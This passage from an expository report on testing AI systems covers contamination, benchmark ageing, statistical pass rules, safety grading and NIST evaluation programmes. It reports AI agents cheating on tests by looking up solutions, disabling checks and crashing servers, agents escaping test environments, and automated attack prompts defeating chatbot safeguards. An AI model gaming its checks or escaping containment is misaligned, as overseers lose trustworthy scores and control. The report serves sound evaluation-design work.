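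Developers also need cases for adjusting settings such as the alert threshold, and these must be separate from the cases used to calculate the reported score. The International Network calls mixing the two one of the most common and consequential mistakes in getting the best performance out of a model. It suggests using a handful of cases for exploring, a larger set for tuning, and a final set, typically 20% to 30% of the cases, that evaluators don't look at until the end. A much lower score on the final set than on the tuning set suggests that the developer fitted the settings to particular cases.

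The documentation should give the definition, the sources and dates of the films, how the radiologists labelled them, every exclusion, the known weaknesses and a version number. Bean and colleagues suggest publishing their checklist with a reason for each item the builder skipped. The hardest test of the documentation is to have a second team build a new test set from it. If the same system scores 92% on the first set and 81% on the second, something that affected the score is missing from the documentation.

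### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a system's training data, and it makes the score partly a measure of memory. Contamination can happen without dishonesty, because language-model developers collect a large part of the public web, where people post benchmarks and discuss the answers. The maker of the invented X-ray system might train on a public archive that also supplied the benchmark's films. Even if the films were different, the same patient could appear in both the training data and the benchmark.

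If the developer shares the training data, a tester can search it for copies of the test items, though an exact search will miss a reworded question or a resized film. For text, the benchmark's makers can put a unique, meaningless code, called a canary string, in every file. Developers can use the code to filter out the files, and a model that can reproduce it was almost certainly trained on them. Failure to reproduce the code doesn't rule this out, because the model may have been trained on a copy with the code removed.

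The most informative check for contamination is to write new items of the same kind and compare scores. Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), using about 1,200 new problems of similar difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while many leading models scored about the same. Contamination can therefore raise a score enough to decide whether a system passes, but the effect varies between models, so a tester can't subtract a standard amount from every score.

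A lower score on new items is weak evidence of memorisation if those items are harder. To compare difficulty in the invented benchmark, radiologists who had seen neither set could read samples from both. If they do equally well on the two sets but the system falls from 95% on the old set to 88% on the new one, a likely explanation for the drop is that the system had memorised some of the old films.

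Some systems can also find the answers during the test, which cleaner training data would not prevent. NIST cites a case in which blocking a site that hosted many of the benchmarks lowered performance by about 15%.

### Saturation and ageing

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score so close to the maximum achievable score that their scores no longer distinguish them. That maximum may be well below 100% if the benchmark contains errors.

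In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents fix 500 real software bugs. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its model often failed and found faults in at least 59% of them, including tests that rejected correct fixes. If no agent could fairly pass those roughly 82 problems, the highest fair score would be about 84%, so the leading agents may have had almost no room left to improve.

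Saturation is a bigger problem when a benchmark ranks systems than when it checks conformity. If every smoke alarm on sale passes the smoke test, the test may still be keeping bad alarms off the market. A committee should worry when every system passes but hospitals still report missed cases, because the test has become too easy or measures the wrong thing.

A test named in a standard tends to become less useful over time. International standards normally come up for review every five years, and AI developers may train several generations of models in that time. Bean and colleagues point out that repeated efforts to improve on one benchmark favour techniques that suit it, so scores can lose their meaning even if no test items leak. Real work also changes, as when hospitals buy new X-ray machines but the images in the benchmark stay the same.

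| Remedy | How it works | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewed items | The test body regularly collects new cases by the same method | Memorising old items no longer helps | It is expensive, and the new set may be easier or harder |
| Versioned test | The makers correct faults and publish a numbered edition | Readers know which test produced a score | Scores from different editions may not be comparable |
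| Generated test | A program makes new items for each run | The supply is almost unlimited | The program must know the right answers, and systems can learn its patterns |

Renewal suits the invented X-ray benchmark best. At three minutes a film, three radiologists would need 600 hours in total to label 4,000 films each, which is a lot for one company but manageable for a body that serves a whole market. To check whether the new films are harder than the old ones, the test body could keep an old system that was trained on neither set and run it on both. Generated films seem a poor substitute, because a system that finds artificial collapses well may still miss real ones. Generated items work much better for arithmetic, where a program can change the numbers and calculate the answer.

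All of these remedies need version numbers. A standard can cite a test with a date, which fixes the edition, or without one, which automatically adopts each new edition. A fixed edition gives providers certainty but keeps known errors in force. An undated reference lets the makers of the test change what the law or a contract requires without the committee's agreement. A reasonable compromise is to fix the method of collecting and labelling cases in the standard and let the test body renew the cases. Keeping the cases from developers also helps. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a NIST programme that tests models on blind data.

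### Agents that use tools

An AI agent works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. A scaffold, the software around the model, passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results. An agent's score therefore depends on the model, the scaffold, the tools and the environment it works in. If one scaffold lets the model retry a failed command and another doesn't, the same model may get quite different scores.

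Agents can also pass a test in ways its makers didn't intend. NIST searched the records of its own past tests and found two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the agent accesses information that reveals the solution, for example by looking up a later version of the code it is supposed to fix. In grader gaming, the agent exploits a gap in the automatic scoring, for example by disabling the checks its code would have failed.

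On two of its benchmarks, NIST found that each kind of cheating produced successes in only 0.1% to 0.3% of the records. On a third, a security benchmark, the figure was 4.8%, because agents crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness. These minimum figures are small on average, but an extra 4.8 percentage points could easily raise a system's score above a pass mark.

NIST also cites researchers who made impossible versions of common benchmarks, so that an agent could succeed only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. A test environment that was secure enough for older agents may therefore be inadequate for newer ones.

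Test makers can close known gaps. *CVE-Bench v2.0* (ddkang) describes a new edition of a security benchmark with two major fixes, both of which lowered agents' success rates. Test makers also commonly cut off internet access, but this makes the test less realistic if the agent will have access in use. Providing a saved copy of selected websites, without the answers, would be more realistic.

Repeating a test matters more for agents than for a system that gives one answer per film. Princeton University researchers tested 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times, and found that the same agent often succeeded on one run and failed on the next. Rewording a request without changing its meaning could also make an agent fail. The researchers point out that an agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails different tasks each time, because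 a company can avoid giving it those tasks.

A standard for agents should therefore require testers to repeat runs, try reworded instructions, and report the model version, scaffold, tools, permissions and internet access. It should also require them to read a sample of the records from successful runs, because they can't tell from a score alone whether the agent fixed the bug or switched off the check.

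## Scoring the test and deciding whether the system passes

A later edition of the invented X-ray benchmark has 500 urgent films, each from a different patient. The invented system flags 460 of them, so its sensitivity on the test is 92%. That is above the pass mark of 90%, which the committee chose by deciding how many urgent patients may wait longer. However, another 500 urgent films from the same hospitals might have given 91% or 89%, and the system will be used on patients who were not in the test.

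### These items and all items of the kind

NIST's AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), separates two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is a system's performance on the fixed set of items in the test, while generalised accuracy is its performance on all the similar items that could have been included.

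On fixed hardware, the invented X-ray system gives the same answer every time it reads the same film. Its benchmark accuracy on the 500 urgent films is therefore exactly 92%, and every rerun would flag the same 460. Its generalised accuracy is uncertain because the 500 films are only a sample. A standard nearly always needs the generalised figure, since hospitals will use the system on other films.

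Language models complicate this because they can answer the same question differently on different runs. Suppose a model averages 83% on 100 questions, with five attempts at each. If it always gets the same 83 questions right, its benchmark accuracy is exact, but its generalised accuracy has a standard error (roughly, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) of 3.8 percentage points, and more runs would not reduce it. If it instead gets every question right on 83% of attempts, the standard error is about 1.7 points for both quantities, and more runs would reduce it. An evaluator who treats the 500 answers as independent tests will report 1.7 points in both cases, which is less than half the correct standard error for generalised accuracy in the first case.

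A common method is to average the scores for each question and calculate the standard error from their spread. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, explains that this gives a valid confidence interval for generalised accuracy (accuracy on the wider population of questions) but too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the benchmark's own questions). Two models can also differ significantly on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider population. A supplier who advertises a higher score than a rival's may therefore be right about the benchmark but have no good evidence that its system would do better on the buyer's work.

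Keller and colleagues propose a generalised linear mixed model, a method that other fields have long used but AI evaluators rarely do. A simple version is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, a is the language model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. The method treats the difficulties as draws from a common distribution, usually a bell curve. A language model with a = 2 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty (d = 0) and a 73% chance on a harder one (d = 1). To estimate generalised accuracy, the evaluator averages p over the whole distribution of difficulties, including those of questions nobody has written.

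Keller and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on 22 leading language models. They tested the language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in many languages). The mixed model gave much the same estimates of generalised accuracy as simple averaging, with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, and the method offers some ways to check them.

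The method also provides information about the questions. In GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. In BIG-Bench Hard, the average score was about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each argument question, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. Repeated runs would therefore improve the estimate less for the tables than for the arguments.

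A committee should probably prescribe the simple average for a pass or fail verdict unless it can fix every detail of the mixed model in advance. Two competent assessors using the mixed model could choose slightly different distributions for the difficulties and reach different verdicts on a system close to the pass mark.

Item response theory, a related family of methods, comes from educational testing. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted such models to results from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. For several of the benchmarks, about ten items, each chosen based on earlier answers, were enough to estimate the full score, which cut the amount of testing by 97% to 99%. This is attractive for screening but weak support for a certificate, because ten items can predict a score only if the new system's errors follow a similar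 pattern to those of the 192 earlier ones. The estimate may be wrong for unusual systems, which assessors most need to catch.

### Whether 92% is enough

Each urgent film scores 1 if the invented system flags it and 0 if it doesn't. If the true sensitivity is p, a single score has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of n independent scores has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that variance. The true p is unknown, so the tester uses the measured 92%:

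√(0.92 × 0.08 / 500) ≈ 0.0121, or 1.21 percentage points

A two-sided 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 89.6% to 94.4%. Its lower end is below the pass mark, so the system fails. A one-sided bound puts the whole 5% risk of error on the low side and extends only 1.645 standard errors below the score, to just above 90.0%, so the system passes.

The requirement for the invented system is that the lower end of "the 95% confidence interval" shall reach the mark. Most statisticians would take this to mean the two-sided interval, but a provider could argue that it means the one-sided interval. Two assessors can therefore disagree about what the requirement means, even though it includes a number.

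The formula matters as well. The one above is a textbook approximation that becomes unreliable as percentages approach 100%. Wilson's method, a common improvement, gives a one-sided bound of 89.8%, and an exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives 89.7%. The invented system fails on both. A repaired requirement would read:

> The one-sided 95% lower confidence bound for sensitivity, calculated by the exact binomial method with one result per patient, shall be at least 90%.

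For 500 urgent patients, this means the system has to flag at least 462. A standard could print a table of such counts so nobody has to argue about formulas after the test.

The choice of decision rule determines who bears the cost of the remaining doubt. With 500 independent urgent films and exact bounds, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Flags needed out of 500 | Chance of passing with a true sensitivity of 88% | Chance of passing with a true sensitivity of 92% |
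|---|---|---|---|
| The score reaches 90% | 450 | 9% | 95% |
| The lower bound reaches 90% | 462 | Under 1% | 41% |
| The upper bound reaches 90% | 439 | 59% | Over 99% |

The lower-bound rule protects patients but fails many systems that are good enough. A provider can improve its chances by paying for a larger test. With 2,000 urgent films, a system with a true sensitivity of 92% would pass about 92% of the time. The upper-bound rule, by contrast, fails a system only when there is strong evidence against it, which a small test seldom provides. On 50 films, a system could pass by flagging 41, or 82%. Under this rule, a provider that chose the size of its own test would choose a small one. For a product that can hurt people, the lower-bound rule seems clearly better.

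The invented requirement also sets marks for specificity and for six subgroups. A system has to meet all of them, so the extra marks make a good system more likely to fail without making a bad one more likely to pass. If 150 of the urgent films came from portable machines, a system with a true sensitivity of 90% on those films would fail to prove a sensitivity of at least 85% about half the time. The committee could pay for more portable films or accept a lower level of confidence for subgroups. It should keep the subgroup marks even though good systems sometimes fail them.

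A provider that fails may try again. A system whose true sensitivity is exactly 90% has up to a 5% chance of passing each time, so over ten attempts, each on new films, the chance of at least one pass could reach 40%. The standard therefore needs to limit the number of attempts, or at least require the provider to report them all.

### Several films from one patient

So far, each film has come from a different patient. Suppose instead that the 500 films came from 100 patients, five films each, and the laboratory counted films even though the invented requirement says to count patients. The results for one patient tend to agree, because an unusual chest shape or an old scar appears on all five films. Within-patient correlation measures this agreement on a scale from 0, where the result on one film gives no information about the others, to 1, where all five always agree.

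If each result has variance v, and the correlation is ρ, the variance of the sum of m results from one patient is made up of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of ρv:

mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The term in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance. With five films per patient and a correlation of 0.3, it is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 500 films provide about as much information as 227 independent ones. The standard error rises from 1.21 to 1.80 points, and the one-sided bound from the textbook formula falls to about 89.0%. The system no longer passes, even with the formula that gives the highest bound of the three.

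Large groups can increase the variance more than this, even with a tiny correlation. If the 500 films came from 500 patients but only five hospitals, a correlation of 0.02 within each hospital would almost triple the variance (1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98). The laboratory could hardly estimate that correlation from five hospitals, let alone rule it out. A committee that can afford only 500 films should usually collect a few from each of many hospitals.

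### Failures too rare to count

Some failures should almost never happen, and a test may not find any. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. If 300 tests find no failures, they support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and 3,000 tests with no failures support the claim that it is below 0.1%. The earlier figures for hidden instructions and for hours of operation in functional safety come from the same reasoning.

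A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so one failure in 300 tests supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 1.6%. If developers repair the failure and then rerun the same 300 cases without any failures, they have shown that the repair worked on those cases, but they need 300 new cases to apply the rule again.

The rule depends on four assumptions that learned systems often violate:

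- The tests are independent. If a tester writes ten attacks on a chatbot and makes 30 small variations of each, the 300 attempts may be worth little more than ten, which would support only "below 26%".
- The tests resemble real use, in the right proportions. If one user in 100 writes in Welsh, 3,000 representative tests include about 30 in Welsh. With no failures, the bound for Welsh speakers is about 10%, not 0.1%.
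- The tester notices every failure. If an automatic grader misses one failure in five, 300 clean results support "below 1.25%".
- The system and the way people use it stay the same after the test.

Ordinary machines violate these assumptions too, but engineers often know which conditions cause failures, such as heat or vibration, and can test those separately. A learned system's errors may be concentrated in a kind of input that nobody has thought to test separately. The bound then holds for the average user but could be badly wrong for people who send that kind of input.

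A failure rate also doesn't measure how harmful the failures are. Two chatbots might each fail three times in 3,000 tests, one by being rude and the other by giving working instructions for a nerve agent. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 AI safety benchmarks, found that 79% reduced safety to rates of passing and failing and ignored severity. It recommends combining likelihood with severity, as safety engineers do. A standard could set a separate limit for each level of severity. For the worst level, though, the number of tests needed would soon become impractical, so the provider would also need other safeguards.

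### Average success and success every time

An AI agent that completes 90% of its tasks on average may be dependable or erratic. If it has a 90% chance of completing every task, independently on each run, the chance that it completes a given task in all five of five runs is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the chance that it does so at least once is 99.999%. If it instead always completes the same 90 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other ten, the average, the all-five rate and the at-least-once rate are all 90%. A provider could truthfully advertise any of the three figures for the erratic agent.

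The right score to use depends on how people use the agent. A programmer who can run it five times and keep the version that passes the checks needs only one success. For a customer who asks once for a refund, the average success rate matters, because it is the chance that the agent handles that request correctly. A company that lets the agent handle the same kind of refund thousands of times unsupervised needs it to succeed every time.

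In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, extending the 14-model study that the Princeton University researchers described to NIST. They again ran each task five times, using the 26 τ-bench tasks without known grading errors and the 165 public validation tasks of GAIA. GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants that have to browse the web and handle files. Where possible, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words, so most of the remaining variation came from the hardware and servers.

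They calculated outcome consistency as

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p̂ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and p̂ is the share of runs in which the agent completed a particular task. A task that the agent completes in all five runs, or in none, contributes 1. Four successes out of five contribute 0.36, and three contribute 0.04.

An agent that always fails therefore has perfect consistency, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. The score also depends on the number of runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average about 0.2 over five runs and approach 0 only over many more. A standard that used this formula would have to specify the number of runs.

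Outcome consistency was low across all the models. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but carry them out in a different order, so an auditor reading the record of one successful run can't assume that the next will look the same. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

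The researchers also tested the agents with tools that failed 20% of the time, data in changed formats, and five rewordings of each instruction. Most agents coped well with the technical faults, but the rewording affected some much more than others. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, although the agents' estimates of their own success became better calibrated and they broke safety rules less often.

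These results are good evidence that people writing standards can't infer reliability from accuracy, but weaker evidence of how reliable any particular agent is. The researchers used only one scaffold for each benchmark. The newest models in the study date from mid-2026, and their successors may be more consistent. With 26 tasks and an average success rate of 80%, the choice of tasks alone could produce a standard error of up to 8 percentage points, no matter how many times each agent repeated them.

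Rabanser and colleagues left safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare, severe failures. They also argue that reliability requirements should be stricter for more autonomous agents. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest might be useful to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable without supervision. Princeton University asked NIST to recommend that evaluation reports include the variation between runs for each task, as well as the average.

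For an unsupervised agent, a committee could write: "The agent shall complete at least 85% of the tasks in all five runs, and shall make no payment above the authorised amount in any run." The second condition would need its own upper bound on the rate of unauthorised payments, because 500 runs with no such payment show at best that the rate is below 0.6%.

### Grades relative to other systems

Sometimes people can't agree on an acceptable failure rate but still want to know whether a system is better or worse than the others available. AILuminate, a safety benchmark for general-purpose chatbots, addresses this by grading each system against a reference. MLCommons, a non-profit engineering consortium, developed it with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe version 1.0 in *AILuminate*.

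The benchmark covers 12 categories of hazard in three groups. The physical group includes violent crime, suicide and self-harm, and weapons of mass destruction. The non-physical group includes fraud, hate and invasions of privacy. The contextual group consists of sexual content and specialised advice, which may be acceptable in one product but not in another. For each category, a written policy distinguishes acceptable answers from violating ones. For example, a chatbot may describe a violent crime but not encourage or enable one.

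MLCommons bought the prompts from three suppliers and drew two sets of 12,000 from the same pool, each with 1,000 prompts per category. Developers can practise on one set, with 10% freely available and the rest available on request. MLCommons keeps the other set hidden for official tests and holds some prompts in reserve to replace used ones and to look for signs that developers have tuned their systems to the test. Half the imagined users ask directly for something harmful, while the rest know a few simple tricks, such as pretending to be safety researchers.

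Several language models grade the answers together, and people check a small share. MLCommons keeps secret which models it uses, because a developer who knew could use the same models to block any answer they would reject. The developer's system could then score perfectly without being perfectly safe. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the graders.

The system's score is the percentage of its answers that the graders mark as violating. MLCommons sets the reference score at the second-best score among systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly open weights. The last column of the table assumes a reference score of 2%.

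| Grade | Boundary | Violating answers, if the reference has 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% violating answers | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | Above 0.1%, up to 1% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | Between 1% and 3% |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but under 3 times the reference rate | 3% to just under 6% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 6% or more |

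A relative grade avoids an argument about what is acceptable, and it shows a buyer whether safer systems are feasible. But a system's grade can change even when the system doesn't. If better small models lowered the reference rate of violating answers from 2% to 1%, a chatbot with a 1% rate would drop from Very Good to Good. MLCommons wants expectations to rise in this way. A contract or standard that required "at least Very Good" would have to specify the edition and the reference system, or a provider could stop conforming without having changed its system.

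Grader error makes the boundaries between grades less certain. Ghosh and colleagues tuned the graders to avoid passing harmful answers, so the graders mark many harmless ones as violating. The same bias affects the reference system's results, which reduces the bias's effect on the grades but doesn't remove it. Suppose a chatbot's true violation rate is 0.5% and the reference's is 1%, and the graders also mark 1% of harmless answers as violating. The measured rates would be about 1.5% and 2%, so the ratio would be 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the chatbot would get Good instead of Very Good. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the error band for one system can span several grades.

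The Excellent grade has no reference to offset the bias. If the graders wrongly marked even 0.2% of harmless answers as violations, a perfect chatbot could never be Excellent. The grade is also hard to support statistically. A system can earn it with 12 violations in 12,000 answers, but the 95% upper bound on its violation rate would then be about 0.16%. The system could have at most six violations to show a rate below 0.1%. Each hazard category has 1,000 prompts, so even a result with no violations in a category shows only that the rate there is below 0.3%.

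The test's scope is narrow, as Ghosh and colleagues also make clear. Each test consists of one prompt and one answer, so it can't detect a chatbot that gives in only after a long conversation. The prompts and policies follow American norms, and there was no public comment period. The graders check whether medical advice comes with a disclaimer but not whether it is correct. Because the score counts only violations, a chatbot that refused every request would be graded Excellent. In the results MLCommons published for systems from 2024, the small open model Gemma 2 9B got the same grade, Very Good, as the much more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The grades may be a fair comparison of the two systems' safety on these prompts, but they don't measure usefulness.

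The most serious limitation is that the test does not include skilled attackers. In an early experiment for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of automatic improvement. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several leading models were rated Good or Very Good under standard use, but every model tested became less safe under deliberate attack. A buyer whose chatbot will be open to the public should therefore treat the ordinary grade as evidence only about ordinary misuse.

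MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that the organization had benchmarked 109 models by May 2026. The main safety benchmark was still at version 1.0 in June, with public results in English and French. MLCommons had also released a draft benchmark, version 0.5, that measures how much less safe a system becomes when someone tries to bypass its safeguards with text alone or with text and images. While this benchmark is in development, MLCommons tests only open-weight models on it and does not name them in its report.

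MLCommons (2026) also plans a risk label to summarise the results for buyers and managers. It argues that ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, doesn't specify the measurements needed to show that a model's risks are within acceptable limits. This is true, but the label would need to show the error band and the edition to be of much use as evidence of conformity. Google and Microsoft back the programme and also sell systems that it could grade.

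MLCommons reports that parts 2 and 3 of ISO/IEC 42119, the series on testing AI, cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing, which does not oblige anyone to use them. MLCommons is also helping to write part 8, which Singapore proposed, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). ISO's scope for part 8 includes methods for analysing and interpreting test results. Part 8 was still under development in June 2026, so the committee has time to decide how testers should report uncertainty and whether a grade may depend on a reference that changes.

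## Running the test: open tools, withheld data and leaderboards

A provider that runs its own test can choose favourable settings, repeat the test until it gets a good score, and publish only that one. Open testing makes this harder, but people use the phrase for three different arrangements.

Anyone can download open test software, which puts questions to a model and marks the answers. They can check the code for mistakes and repeat a run, but they can't tell how many runs the provider did before the one it reported.

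With open access, anyone who accepts the rules can enter a system in a shared testbed, so a start-up gets the same test as a large company. Somebody has to pay for the testbed, and its operator decides who has to wait and which results to publish.

With open publication, the operator releases the results, the test items or both. Buyers can use the results to compare systems, and anyone can use the items to check the answer key, but publishing the items makes contamination more likely.

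A sequestered test reduces that risk because a third party runs it and withholds the items from developers. But outsiders can't inspect the items either. Researchers could find the errors in MMLU because its questions were public. Similar errors in a hidden test might cause good systems to fail for years. The test body can publish its method and a sample of items, let a few independent experts read the rest, and release items once it has replaced them.

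It also matters whose computer runs the test. NIST (2019) invited developers to submit software that detects activities in video, such as a person opening a car boot, and ran it on its own hardware with footage withheld from them. In a later version of the test, NIST (2024) let participants run their systems on their own machines and submit only the outputs, using a test set that had already served in several rounds since 2022. This is cheaper, but NIST can't see whether a participant corrected the outputs by hand or tuned its system to footage it already had.

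Many developers of large language models won't give testers the model, so a tester has to send the questions to the developer's servers. The questions then stay secret only if the developer doesn't keep them.

Sometimes even the rules of a test are secret. The US government declined to produce key documents about its voluntary framework for testing AI models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without them, outsiders can't judge what it means that a model has been through the tests. PYMNTS and others also reported that AI agents escaped from test environments in 2026, and containment has since become part of testbed design.

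### Text retrieval

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST has run since 1992, tests systems that search large collections of documents. NIST's *TREC Lingo* describes the yearly cycle. In spring, the organisers give registered teams the documents and some practice queries. They release the test queries, without answers, two or three weeks before the results are due. NIST's assessors then judge which of the retrieved documents are relevant. The teams compare methods at a conference in November, and other researchers get the data later.

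The first TREC collection had about 750,000 documents, far too many for anyone to judge against every query. NIST therefore uses pooling, in which assessors read only the top-ranked documents from each system. If 30 systems each contribute their top 100 for a query, the assessors have at most 3,000 to read, and usually far fewer because the lists overlap. Scoring normally treats documents outside the pool as irrelevant, so a later system that finds relevant documents outside the pool can score lower than it should.

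According to NIST's *About TREC*, retrieval systems became about twice as effective in TREC's first six years. Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, cite researchers who ran each year's systems on the original 1992 collection and found that most had improved significantly by 1997. Because the collection stayed the same, easier queries don't seem to explain the improvement.

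Rowe and colleagues, whom NIST hired, also estimated that each dollar spent on TREC produced $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits. The estimate is rough because they asked researchers what TREC's resources were worth to them. Of the 93 American researchers surveyed, 66 had applied TREC's evaluation methods to other data, which is better evidence of its usefulness. Before TREC, the largest test collection in common use had about 12,000 documents. TREC's influence on web search weakened from the early 2000s, when search companies were working with far larger collections.

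TREC also reduces the incentive to cheat. It has no official winners, and participants may not use their results in advertising. NIST publishes every submission with the name of the organisation that made it, according to its *Call for Participation* (2026). A conformity test can't copy all of this, because providers take such tests to be able to tell customers and regulators about the results. Conformity tests therefore need stronger protection against cheating than TREC does.

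Two of TREC's methods would be useful in a standard. NIST's *Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) 2025* describes a video search test that used new queries each year alongside a fixed set, which measured progress from 2022 to 2025. The organisers can therefore renew the test and still compare results with earlier years. In 2026, a new track called AutoJudge has AI graders mark the other tracks' submissions before the human judgements are available, then ranks the graders by how well they agree with the human judges.

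### Face recognition

Face recognition testing began in 1993 with FERET, a US Department of Defense programme. It collected 14,126 photographs of 1,199 people, gave researchers some of the images for development and held back the rest for tests. NIST later ran separate rounds of testing, including in 2000, 2002 and 2006, and has accepted new algorithms continuously since 2017. The current series is the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation.

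A developer packages its algorithm as a software library that works with NIST's test program. NIST runs it on its own computers, using photographs such as visa pictures and police mugshots that the developer never sees, and publishes the error rates under the developer's name. NIST limits how often a developer can submit a new algorithm, so developers cannot easily learn about the hidden photographs by making small changes and watching the score.

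In the tests, the best systems failed to match 79% of pairs of photographs of the same person in 1993 and about 1% in 2006, with the threshold set so that one comparison in 1,000 between different people produced a false match. Cameras and photographs also improved over that time, so better algorithms account for only part of the change. In 2018, the best algorithms failed in about 0.2% of searches of a database of 26.6 million photographs, compared with 4% in 2014.

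In 2019 NIST also compared error rates across demographic groups for 189 algorithms from 99 developers, which a single company would have found hard to do. For many algorithms, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common in some groups than in others. Some algorithms had much smaller differences, which showed that large ones were avoidable. Buyers could look up the results for a particular algorithm.

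The photographs are sensitive government records, so outsiders can't check them for labelling errors. The tested algorithm may also be a prototype, and a product adds its own camera, threshold and operators. A buyer relying on the result has to ask whether the product uses the tested version and a similar threshold.

### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

On 27 July 2026, NIST announced its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which applies the sequestered approach to many kinds of task. Under the road map (NIST, 2026), outsiders can take part in two ways. A data provider contributes a task and a dataset that nobody else can access, and learns how leading models perform on it. This could suit an organisation such as a hospital, which has realistic data that it can't publish and no staff to run a test. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same hidden data.

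Participation in NIST's programme is voluntary and open to anyone who accepts the rules. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, but in the early phases it selects datasets by how easy they are to add and how useful they are likely to be. NIST's *FAQs* explain that it protects data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive material that isn't secret. Over four phases, NIST will accept a very limited number of new tests and models, then a small number, then a large number, and finally a continuing supply. It hopes to reach hundreds of tasks but hasn't set dates for the phases.

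The three initial tasks all use images. In the first, a model decides whether a picture of electrical measurements shows zero, one or two quantum dots, which are tiny structures that can trap single electrons. In the second, it checks whether a list of genetic variants matches an image of DNA sequencing data. In the third, it decides whether three video frames show a public safety event.

By mid-August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed one unnamed example model. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes it as open source and released in autumn 2025. Lower scores are better on all three tasks. The last column, calculated from NIST's formulas, gives the score of a system that ignores the images.

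| Task | Trials | Example model's score (95% interval) | Score without looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | At most 0.22 |
| Genetic variants | 10,000 | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) | 0.50 |
| Public safety events | 3,000 | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) | 1 |

In the quantum dot test, the model gives a probability for each of the three answers, and NIST (2026) averages the squared errors. A system that always gave each answer a probability of one third would score at most (4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9)/3, or about 0.22, and the example model did worse.

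For the genetic task, NIST (2026) averages the rates of the two kinds of error, so a system that always gave the same answer would score 0.5. The example model again did worse than that, and reversing all its answers would have improved its score to about 0.44. NIST chose images from difficult regions of the genome, so the result doesn't show how the model would do on images from easier regions.

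The public safety score looks excellent but needs more care. NIST (2026) treats a false alarm as 20 times as costly as a missed event and assumes that events occur in 1% of cases. After scaling, the formula is:

score = miss rate + 1,980 × false alarm rate

With 3,000 trials, a single false alarm would add at least 0.66 to the score. If NIST applied this formula as published, the example model must have raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of the events.

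NIST calculates the interval by bootstrapping, or repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed results. If those results contain no false alarms, neither do the new samples, so the interval reflects only the uncertainty about misses. By the rule of three, even 3,000 trials without a false alarm would support only the claim that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%, and a rate just under that could add almost 2 to the score. The test therefore can't rule out that the model is worse, by NIST's measure, than a system that never raises an alarm.

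The weights also deserve scrutiny, since an emergency service might well consider missing a fire worse than checking a video unnecessarily. Readers can examine the weights because the formula is public, although they can't see the test images. NIST warns that performance on these few tasks may not carry over to new data, and it doesn't endorse the models it tests.

### Open tools and test facilities

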